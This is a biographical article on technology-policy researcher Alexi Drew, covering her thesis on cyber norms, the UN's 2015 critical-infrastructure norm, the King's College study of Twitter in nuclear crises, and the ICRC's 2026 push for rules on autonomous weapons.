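# Alexi Drew: career and work on cyber norms, social media in crises and technology policy

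## Education and doctoral research on cyber norms

Alexi Drew is a British-trained researcher on technology and international security who has worked on norms for behaviour in computer networks, social media in international crises, and policy for new technologies such as artificial intelligence. According to *Alexi Drew*, an undated profile by the humanitarian research body Elrha, she is a technology policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross.

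| Dates | Position |
|---|---|
| 2011 to 2018 | Three degrees, from the University of East Anglia and Royal Holloway, University of London |
| From 2018 | Lecturer, Charles University, Prague (no end date given) |
| Probably by July 2020 | Research associate, King's College London (no start or end date given) |
| No dates given | RAND Europe, a policy research institute |
| No start date given | Technology policy adviser, ICRC |

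The date for her time at King's is inferred from Williams and Drew's *Escalation by Tweet*, which the college published in July 2020. The study examines how international leaders used Twitter during recent crises, some of which involved nuclear-armed states. Her two fullest public profiles do not mention RAND Europe. The only indication of when she joined the ICRC is Elrha's profile, which says she had been there "for over a year". The profile also lists her as a member of an advisory group at the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a department created in February 2023, so it must have been written then or later.

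Drew's profile on The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, dates from her time at King's. It lists a BA in politics, philosophy and economics from East Anglia (2011), followed by an MSc in transnational security studies (2012) and a PhD in international relations (2018), both from Royal Holloway. It lists no degree from King's, where she held a research post at the Centre for Science and Security Studies.

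### The doctoral thesis

Royal Holloway awarded Drew's doctorate on 15 May 2018 for the thesis *Cyber-Security: An Analysis of International and Domestic Norm Emergence*. Ben O'Loughlin supervised it. Maura Conway of Dublin City University was the external examiner, and Tom Dyson of Royal Holloway was the internal examiner. These details come from Royal Holloway's list of doctoral students in political communication.

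Neither the thesis nor an abstract appears to be online, so its cases, method and findings are not on the public record. The fullest description is one line at The Conversation, according to which Drew examined norms on cyber capabilities and how state and non-state actors construct them. "Cyber capabilities" presumably means the tools and skills for operating against other people's networks.

The thesis's title and academic setting offer some clues to its approach, but they do not establish what Drew argued. The title indicates two levels of analysis, within countries and between them. It also uses "norm emergence", the international relations term for the first stage in a well-known account of how norms come about. In that account, persuasion drives the first stage, which fits the work of O'Loughlin's other students on the Royal Holloway list. They studied communication and persuasion,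 covering perceptions of terrorism in Spain, media technologies in the Egyptian and Syrian protests of 2011, and the narratives behind Chinese foreign policy.

### What a norm is and how one emerges

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or other actors should behave, and it need not be legally binding. A cyber norm concerns what actors may do with or to computer networks. One example is that they should not attack another state's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

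In *Cyber Norm Emergence at the United Nations*, Maurer (2011) uses a narrower definition from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Identity matters here because an official who follows a norm asks what a state like hers does in a situation like this one. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen call this reasoning the logic of appropriateness. They distinguish it from the logic of expected consequences, in which the official asks what her state would gain, though people use both.

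Some norms are unwritten, and Maurer's examples come from the United States. The Clinton administration and then the Bush administration shied away from authorising attacks on financial systems, whether to pursue terrorists or in the run-up to the 2003 Iraq war. The United States has also identified targets that it does not intend to hit, hoping that opponents will follow the same unspoken rule. Maurer treats these only as early signs of a norm. One country's policy of restraint becomes a norm when others come to expect it and practise it themselves.

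A treaty, by contrast, legally binds the states that formally join it, usually by signing and then ratifying it, and a breach gives the other parties a legal claim. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, in force since 2004, is one example. A norm has no list of parties and needs no ratification, so states can agree on it much more easily, but they can also abandon it much more easily. The distinction is not always clear, because states often write an established norm into a treaty later, and a norm can draw on existing law for its content, as the UN norm discussed below does.

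Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages:

- **Emergence.** "Norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. They need arguments, and they also need an organisational platform, such as a UN committee, from which to make them.
- **Cascade.** Once enough states have come over, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads.
- **Internalisation.** States follow the norm as a matter of course.

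A norm may not get through all three stages, and it can also weaken. Maurer gives the ban on torture as an example. In 2011 he placed cyber norms in the first stage, though he thought they were developing astonishingly fast by the usual standards of international relations. He also conceded that the model does not explain advances and setbacks within the process. This is a weakness because UN talks on cyber norms have consisted largely of both.

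### One UN norm, from proposal to breach

The norm against attacking critical infrastructure illustrates this process. The UN agreed on it in 2015, three years before Drew finished her doctorate, and it involves both of the levels in her thesis title. There is no evidence that she used it as a case.

When American diplomats proposed that states leave each other's critical infrastructure alone, they were extending abroad a priority that several governments already had at home. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, traces the concern to the Clinton administration, which identified a need to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Obama administration later issued a framework for improving that infrastructure's security, and Germany passed a law requiring infrastructure operators to improve their security.

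The UN talks they joined predated the proposal. Russia had started them, introducing a draft resolution on information security in the General Assembly from 1998 onwards. A first Group of Governmental Experts, a small panel of specialists nominated by states, began work in 2004 and failed to agree on a report. The United States then voted against the Russian resolution for four years, but co-sponsored it in 2010. In September 2011 Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed an "international code of conduct for information security". Maurer's history shows that several norm entrepreneurs were active at the UN at once and did not all promote the same norm.

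In the spring of 2015, the United States proposed several cyber norms for peacetime. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, argued in a speech in Seoul that stability required broad agreement on what counts as irresponsible behaviour. While the new Group of Governmental Experts was finishing its work, Just Security, a law and policy site, described the American proposals. It wrote that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure by cyberattack or target each other's cyber emergency responders, and that they should help other states investigate attacks launched from their own territory.

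The group had experts from 20 states, including Russia, China, the United States, Brazil, Egypt, Estonia, Ghana, Israel, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan (Savage, *2015 GGE Norms*). The chair reported consensus in a letter of 26 June 2015, which the United Nations (2015) published with the report. The experts recommended eleven norms but only "noted" the rival code of conduct, which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had by then also backed. The General Assembly later adopted a resolution by consensus, calling on all states to be guided by the report. Meyer (2020), a senior adviser at the ICT4Peace Foundation, counts the result among the UN's few accomplishments in restraining offensive cyber operations and stresses that all five permanent members of the Security Council took part.

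The norm they accepted is narrower than the slogan. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces the text in *GGE Recommendations International Law* (2019). A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. The norm uses the word "should", and the experts presented all eleven norms as "voluntary, non-binding", in the words of the United Nations report.

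This added little on infrastructure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, which raises two objections. The first is that "critical infrastructure" covers too much. The US Department of Homeland Security counts film studios as part of its commercial facilities sector, so North Korea's hack of Sony was probably an attack on critical infrastructure. The second is that Article 2(4) of the UN Charter already prohibits the threat or use of force, including destructive cyberattacks.

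The first objection is sound. The second is a little overstated, since an operation that shuts down a hospital's booking system for a day impairs a public service without obviously amounting to force. But the drafters lost part of that gain by limiting the norm to acts that already break international law. An operation below the threshold of force falls under the norm only if it violates some other legal rule, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, and states disagree about what those rules cover.

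The norm is voluntary and carries no penalty for breaches. Governments can still publicly name those responsible and retaliate by lawful means. POST's *States' use of cyber operations*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science office, records public attributions to Russia of disruptive attacks on targets including Ukraine and the US energy industry. CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, from a Washington think tank, describes Russian cyberattacks that destroyed or damaged Ukrainian infrastructure and data before 2022, and another broad attempt that year. Russia's expert had joined the 2015 consensus. The 2022 attacks are the weaker example of a breach because the American proposal was for peacetime, and Russia and Ukraine were by then openly at war.

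A norm can survive a violation. If other states treat the act as a violation and the accused state denies it, both are still acting as though the norm applies. The public attributions fit that pattern. Less encouragingly, the next round of expert talks, in 2016–17, ended without agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote at the time that the process seemed to have reached a dead end, but a UN record of the discussion shows that states later returned to the subject there and asked for help in putting the existing norms into practice. A witness who had helped to negotiate the 2015 norms has since told a committee of the UK Parliament that opponents are much less constrained than they were. "We could not get that deal today," the witness said. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, the norm has had something like a cascade on paper, but there is little sign that the states most able to break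 it have internalised it.

### Research interests at King's, and Prague

Governments did nearly all of that work. The 2015 experts wrote in their United Nations report that states have the primary responsibility for a secure and peaceful digital environment, but that cooperation would benefit from the "appropriate participation" of companies, academics and civil society. Drew was partly interested in what that participation involves. Her profile at The Conversation lists the growing role of industry in setting international norms as its first specific topic after cyber-security in general, which continues her thesis work on non-state actors. The profile also mentions "multi-stakeholder" approaches to stability in cyberspace, in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments.

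Drew's interests beyond computer networks include disinformation, which is false information spread to deceive, and information operations, the wider category of organised efforts to influence what an audience believes. They also include artificial intelligence and lethal autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The profile describes the whole range, with some self-mockery, as "an unhealthy obsession" with what the internet and digital technologies do to strategic and human security. It lists topics without stating any positions on them.

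The same profile lists her lectureship at Charles University in Prague as starting in 2018, the year of her doctorate, and as ongoing alongside her post at King's. It does not list the subject she taught.

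## King's College London and the study of Twitter in nuclear crises

The only easily found publication from Drew's time at King's is *Escalation by Tweet: Managing the New Nuclear Diplomacy*, which she wrote with the nuclear-weapons scholar Heather Williams. They concluded that a tweet is unlikely to start a crisis between states but can worsen one, and that American officials should stop tweeting once a crisis has begun.

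Drew worked at the Centre for Science and Security Studies, where scientists work with specialists in politics, international relations and history. The centre's members mostly study nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to *King's College London*, a profile by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Drew's background was in cyber norms. Williams had come to the subject through her work on Donald Trump. In *Tweet by Tweet*, Williams (2017) described how she and Jeffrey Michaels had catalogued almost everything Trump had said about nuclear issues over thirty years.

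### How the project worked

The project began with the question "can twitter cause an international conflict?", according to its King's College London web page, *Twitter Escalation*. The Nautilus Institute's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019) describes a workshop whose participants had already concluded that individuals, organisations and even states might use social media to try to provoke nuclear attacks.

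The King's team studied how leaders used Twitter in crises from 2018 to 2020. The project page calls this research "data-driven" but does not explain how the team chose, collected or coded the tweets. In May 2019 the team held a one-day workshop where experts and practitioners from countries including Estonia, Russia, the United States and China discussed social media in conflict.

That month the team ran the first of two simulations, which it called a "Twitter wargame". Three groups of master's students took part, each with facilitators from academia, industry or politics. The team used the results to refine a second simulation in May 2020, two months before the report came out. The project page does not give the results of either.

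A simulation like this can show how players come to misread a message and which parts of a scenario need more work, but not how often real leaders would make the same mistake. Students have no real country at stake and no intelligence service to consult, and they may be more willing than a head of government to escalate just to see what happens. Three groups are also too few to separate the effect of Twitter from ordinary differences between groups. The first simulation was most useful in helping the team design a better one.

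The US Department of Defense and the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, together provided $175,000 for September 2018 to April 2020. The MacArthur Foundation describes the report as "MacArthur-supported", though King's does not list the foundation as a funder. The Defense Department's funding may help explain why most of the recommendations are for the US government.

### From a ladder to a web

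Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. Strategists have long pictured it as a ladder. Herman Kahn, an American researcher of the early nuclear age, drew one with 44 rungs, which The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* describes as ranging from conventional skirmishes to nuclear strikes. A government can use the ladder to judge which rung it is on and whether to climb to the next, but its opponent may judge differently.

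Williams and Drew argue that escalation "now resembles a complex web more than a ladder". In the same month, Hersman (2020) similarly argued in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* that paths to nuclear war had become less predictable. She blamed disinformation and "weaponized social media", a blurred line between conventional and nuclear war, and the spread of power to regional nuclear states. CSIS, summarizing her argument, calls the ladder an enduring but "increasingly unhelpful" image.

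Jeffrey Lewis's novel *The 2020 Commission Report*, which the King's team used to introduce its work, shows what a web of escalation might look like. North Korea shoots down a South Korean airliner by mistake, and South Korea fires a few conventional missiles in return without consulting Washington. Trump, unaware of this, tweets that "Little Rocket Man" will not be a bother much longer. Kim Jong-un takes this to mean that an attack on his regime has begun, and launches nuclear weapons. A single tweet has drawn the United States into a fight between two other countries before it has climbed any rungs of the escalation ladder.

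The web is probably the more realistic picture, but it is harder to test. A ladder implies an order of events that a real crisis can depart from, whereas almost any sequence of events fits a web. The web's value therefore depends on how well it accounts for the way one event leads to another.

### How a tweet could worsen a crisis

Six days after the report came out, Williams described three such routes in *Last week's Twitter hack could have been much, much worse* (2020), a newspaper article based on the team's research.

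A government can escalate by accident. Williams uses the term "collateral messaging" for a message that a leader aims at a domestic audience but that a foreign audience reads differently. Her example is Trump's nickname for Kim, which he probably meant as a show of strength to Americans but North Korea would have taken as baiting.

A Canadian case is better evidence because the reaction is on record. In August 2018 Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's foreign minister, tweeted her alarm at the arrest of the Saudi activist Samar Badawi and called for Badawi's release. Freedman and Williams write in a later book that Freeland was addressing Canadians. Saudi Arabia expelled the Canadian ambassador, halted flights, recalled its students and threatened to freeze new trade, though it did not carry out every threat.

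A government can also escalate a crisis on purpose by spreading false or alarming stories. Williams imagines a conflict between NATO and Russia in which Russian disinformation leads Americans to demand military intervention. More has to go wrong for this kind of escalation to happen, because the story has to reach and convince many people, and their anger then has to sway a government that has its own sources of information.

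A third party, such as a group of hackers, could also push two governments into conflict. The report came out on the day that hackers took over the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and others to run a bitcoin scam, as Axios noted in *Tweeting our way to a nuclear war*. The hackers told a reporter that they had paid a Twitter employee for access. Williams asked what would have happened if they had wanted a war and had tweeted from the account of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The hack showed that outsiders could take over prominent accounts, but it didn't show whether a foreign government would act on such a tweet without checking it.

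Twitter responded by freezing more than 300,000 verified accounts. Williams thought this was necessary but could be dangerous in a crisis, when people rely on social media more than usual.

### The US–Iran crisis of January 2020

In early January 2020 an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. On 3 January Mike Pompeo, the US Secretary of State, sent 23 tweets saying that he had been in contact with allies in the region and that the United States wanted a peaceful resolution. The next day Trump tweeted that the United States had targeted 52 Iranian sites, including cultural ones, and that Iran would "BE HIT VERY HARD AND VERY FAST". Williams asks whether Iranians were supposed to believe Pompeo or Trump.

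She also counted the tweets sent during the ten days of the crisis. Trump sent more than 181, 69 of them about Iran. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister and a fairly active Twitter user, sent 12 about the crisis. An Iranian official trying to work out what Trump intended had to pick out those 69 from the rest and then weigh them against Pompeo's.

This is a good example of how a misreading could happen, but it does not show that one did. Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and both governments then de-escalated. The killing surely mattered more to Iran's leaders than Trump's tweets about it. Governments often combine a threat with an offer of peace, so Iranian officials could have taken both messages at face value.

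Tweets can also calm a crisis. Williams and Drew describe a paradox in which the same tweets that confuse an adversary may also give it a better view of American decision-making and so reduce misperception. Iran's tweets can do the same for the United States. After the missile strike, Zarif tweeted that Iran had concluded its response and did not seek war. In its analysis of the crisis, the USC Center on Public Diplomacy likewise cautions against seeing social media only as a source of tension. It quotes German and French tweets in favour of de-escalation and stability, and suggests that analysts could use such data to judge how likely a crisis is to grow.

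### Why the United States is more exposed

Williams and Drew call the United States "asymmetrically vulnerable" to disinformation on Twitter because of who uses the platform. According to Williams, about 20% of Americans used it in 2020, compared with 6% of Russians and 1% of Indians. China, Iran and North Korea block it. A false story on Twitter can therefore reach a large part of the American public, while the United States has no comparable way to reach the public of most of its adversaries.

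Williams goes too far when she adds that Americans are more likely than any other nationality to read tweets. Her later book with Freedman gives Japan 52 million users, about two in five of its people, and the United Kingdom 16 million, nearly one in four. The American share is about one in five. The United States is more exposed than its adversaries, but several of its allies are at least as exposed as it is.

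Favaro and Williams (2021) later summarised the report more broadly in evidence to a UK parliamentary inquiry. They said it found that democracies with open societies and a free press are asymmetrically vulnerable, and that its recommendations applied equally to the UK. Both versions concern exposure, which is easier to measure than whether people believe what they see.

### "Stop tweeting"

The project page sums up the report's advice as "To manage escalation during crises, stop tweeting." The full recommendation is milder. According to *Refrain From Tweeting During Crises*, an article about the report in the Australian trade publication B&T, leaders and officials should use press releases and official statements, which they can still share on Twitter. Williams and Drew want to stop individual officials from improvising tweets.

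*Escalation by Tweet* recommends doing most of the work before a crisis, since there may be no time to write a plan once one has started. It calls for the Department of Defense to lead a government-wide effort to agree good practice on social media and a plan for coordinating tweets. It also recommends that the government build public resilience to disinformation and learn more about how other states use these platforms, and that Twitter remove accounts running influence operations aimed at a crisis in progress.

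Most of this guidance is sensible and would take little effort to adopt, but it can restrain a Secretary of State much more easily than a president, and the president was the main source of the problem. In the Iranian case, a coordination plan would have helped only if Trump had agreed to follow it.

### Are tweets just cheap talk?

A year earlier, in July 2019, the team's initial findings had sounded less alarming. They suggested that social media was "not as escalatory as often portrayed" by the media and think tanks, according to National Defense University's *Spotlight Seminar* (2019), which announced a talk on the research. People usually interpreted messages through what they already believed. CSIS's *Mean Tweets*, which announced a talk on the same findings, adds that tweets are mostly "cheap talk", a game theory term for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, so the receiver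 has little reason to believe them.

By July 2020 Williams and Drew were writing that social media had "the potential to be a disruptive technology and exacerbate tensions during crises". The two statements are compatible, because most tweets can be harmless while a few are dangerous. The team already thought in 2019 that tweets could escalate a crisis under certain conditions, by affecting how leaders make decisions. But the emphasis had changed, and the crisis with Iran, which came between the two statements, may be part of the reason.

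Later experiments complicate the idea of cheap talk. In *Cheap Tweets?*, Harris and Lin-Greenberg (2024) tested whether people find a threat less credible when it is tweeted. In 2021 they showed 977 members of the American public, and foreign policy experts in the United States, India and Singapore, mock tweets and White House statements from an imaginary confrontation with Iran. The public rated the credibility of the official statements at 3.30 out of 5 and the tweets at 3.22, while the experts rated them at 3.10 and 3.11, according to MIT News' *In international relations, it's the message, not the medium*. Capital letters and exclamation marks made no difference to credibility.

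These results suggest that moving a threat from Twitter to a press release will not make it less alarming. They do not show that tweets are costly signals, since a press release may also be cheap talk. The benefit of a press release would have to come from the drafting, because more people check it before it goes out. About 73% of respondents assumed that governments already produce tweets in the same way as official statements. If foreign officials assume this too, they may mistake a president's impulsive tweet for considered policy, which strengthens the case Williams and Drew were making.

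### The later book

Williams continued this research in "Thermonuclear Twitter?" (2022), a chapter written with Vipin Narang, and then in a book written with Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, for the Adelphi series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The book covers the India–Pakistan crisis of 2019, the US–Iran crisis of 2020, China's messaging on Covid-19 and Russia's conflict with Ukraine. Drew did not co-write either work, so neither is evidence of her views.

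The book is more sceptical than the report. In *Changing the Narrative*, a post summarising its findings, Freedman writes that "a tweet alone cannot escalate a crisis." Information campaigns work alongside military and economic power, and they persuade people at home much better than people abroad. In the 2019 crisis, they strengthened the Indian government but made little difference to what Pakistan did. These findings cast most doubt on the route in which a hostile government deliberately uses disinformation to push another into escalating, and less on accidental escalation. Freedman accepts that a campaign can rally a leader's own public and so add to the pressure to escalate, and the book describes the Canadian tweet as having unintentionally escalated a dispute.

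Freedman also suggests that the worry about Twitter diplomacy may have been largely "a Donald Trump phenomenon", because Trump tweeted impetuously and without consultation. The record on North Korea supports him. Trump tweeted in January 2018 that his nuclear button was "much bigger & more powerful" than Kim's, but he had made his "fire and fury" threat the year before in remarks to journalists at a golf course. According to Freedman and Williams, the most dangerous moment came when Trump planned to tweet an order for the families of American troops to leave South Korea, which Pyongyang would probably have read as a sign of imminent attack. Aides talked him out of it. The order would have been alarming in any medium, though on Twitter he could have issued it before anyone could object. Freedman added that Trump could become president again, as he did in January 2025.

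Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, renamed it X, began selling the blue check mark that had shown an account was authentic, and disbanded the trust and safety teams. Sherwood argues in *Exiting Musk's Twitter Has Compromised Nuclear Communication Channels* that these changes have made the report's advice to the company even harder to put into practice. She describes an account with a purchased check mark that falsely announced the death of a Sudanese rebel leader to more than 1.7 million people. Unlike the hackers of 2020, this impostor did not have to break into a real account to appear credible.

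## RAND Europe, the ICRC and artificial intelligence

No readily available RAND page names Drew, so her post at RAND Europe is unconfirmed, as are her title, her dates there and any publications from that time.

### The ICRC post

Her work at the ICRC is slightly better documented, though only in a profile by Elrha. According to the profile, she advises on international norms and regulations for technologies such as AI, and on the role of those technologies in conflict prevention. She is also interested in the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, cyber-security and platform governance (the rules for what people may do on services such as social media).

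Conflict prevention is a slightly surprising part of the job, because international humanitarian law, the ICRC's main legal concern, covers how wars are fought rather than whether they should start. It sounds closer to Drew's earlier research on how tweets can worsen a crisis, but the profile gives no details. The profile also omits her unit, whom she advises and why Elrha lists her. Because it is undated and nothing newer confirms the post, she may have left by late 2026.

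Drew's other roles have mostly been in cyber policy and in supporting women who work in security. The UK government group that Elrha says she belongs to is the Cyber Technology External Advisory Group. She also mentors for Girl Security, a nonprofit that supports young women in security careers. Women in International Security UK thanks her as a former member of its leadership team on its *Meet our leadership team* page, but doesn't give her role or dates. The same list includes a Heather Williams, presumably her co-author on *Escalation by Tweet*.

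Drew's own views on AI are harder to establish. Elrha credits her with "multiple publications on cyber and related technologies" but names none of them, and her profile at The Conversation, from her time at King's, lists AI and lethal autonomous weapons only as research interests. She may have set out a position in a talk, an article or evidence to Parliament, but neither profile mentions one. The ICRC's public positions are the organisation's own, and there is no record of whether she helped shape them.

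### What the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapon systems and restricts the rest. Its advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that these weapons are already in use and spreading fast. The ICRC's main worry is that users probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

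International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander who does not know what a weapon will hit has little basis for either judgement.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed two rules for any future treaty. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks. A house can become a lawful target while soldiers are firing from it, but autonomous weapons still could not attack it under this rule, because it is a target only through its use.

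One objection to the first rule is that soldiers may lawfully kill enemy soldiers with rifles and artillery, so ruling out one more weapon seems arbitrary. A government expecting an infantry assault would also lose a useful defence. The best reply is that a person's legal status can change in seconds, while a tank's is usually much more stable. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, and a machine would have to recognise this from sensor data.

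The word "directly" also limits the ban, which presumably covers only weapons that select people themselves as targets. A weapon that destroys a tank will often kill its crew, and the ICRC's second rule would make little sense if the first prohibited this. This limit makes the ban more practical for armed forces, but it leaves many soldiers exposed to autonomous attack whenever they are in or near military equipment.

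Both rules rest on the broader principle of human control. On 18 November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on governments to protect "meaningful human control" over force before it is too late. Six days later, in a statement to the UN Security Council, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, argued that humans must stay in control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons or technology the parties use (ICRC, 2026).

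This principle covers more than a treaty on autonomous weapons could. Software that recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon if an officer decides whether to attack. But an officer who has a few seconds to approve each recommendation, and no independent way to check it, may have very little control in practice. A rule that only required a human to give final approval would not address this problem.

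### The Geneva talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons through separate protocols. The ICRC wanted states to start negotiating a new protocol at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026.

A Group of Governmental Experts had spent three years on preparatory work. It produced a draft report in July 2026, and before the last session the ICRC was mainly concerned that states might weaken it. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged them to keep the existing elements as a baseline, beginning with the description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It called this description "workable and principled" and said that states must not weaken it or reduce its scope. Every other provision depends on the description, so a narrow enough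 definition would let states accept a strict ban that covered almost none of their own weapons.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's 128 states parties still faced the harder question of whether to turn that work into law.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a five-day conference that began in disarray because Russia blocked the agenda. It ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November, after Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or legal status, so a later meeting would have to decide whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

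In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the international lawyer Ziegler (2026) likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Løvold quotes a statement by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, calling the result "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said that the delay puts civilians at risk because armed forces are already deploying the technology.

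"Empty" is a little strong, since states did commit to producing something and a binding protocol is still possible. But Tegmark is right about the procedure. The compromise keeps the consensus rule, so any state that objected to negotiations in November can also object to the text, its legal status or both.

Governments reached consensus more easily on the 2015 cyber norms, partly because those norms were voluntary. The ICRC is asking for binding rules on weapons that some governments already use or want to build, so those governments have much more reason to refuse.
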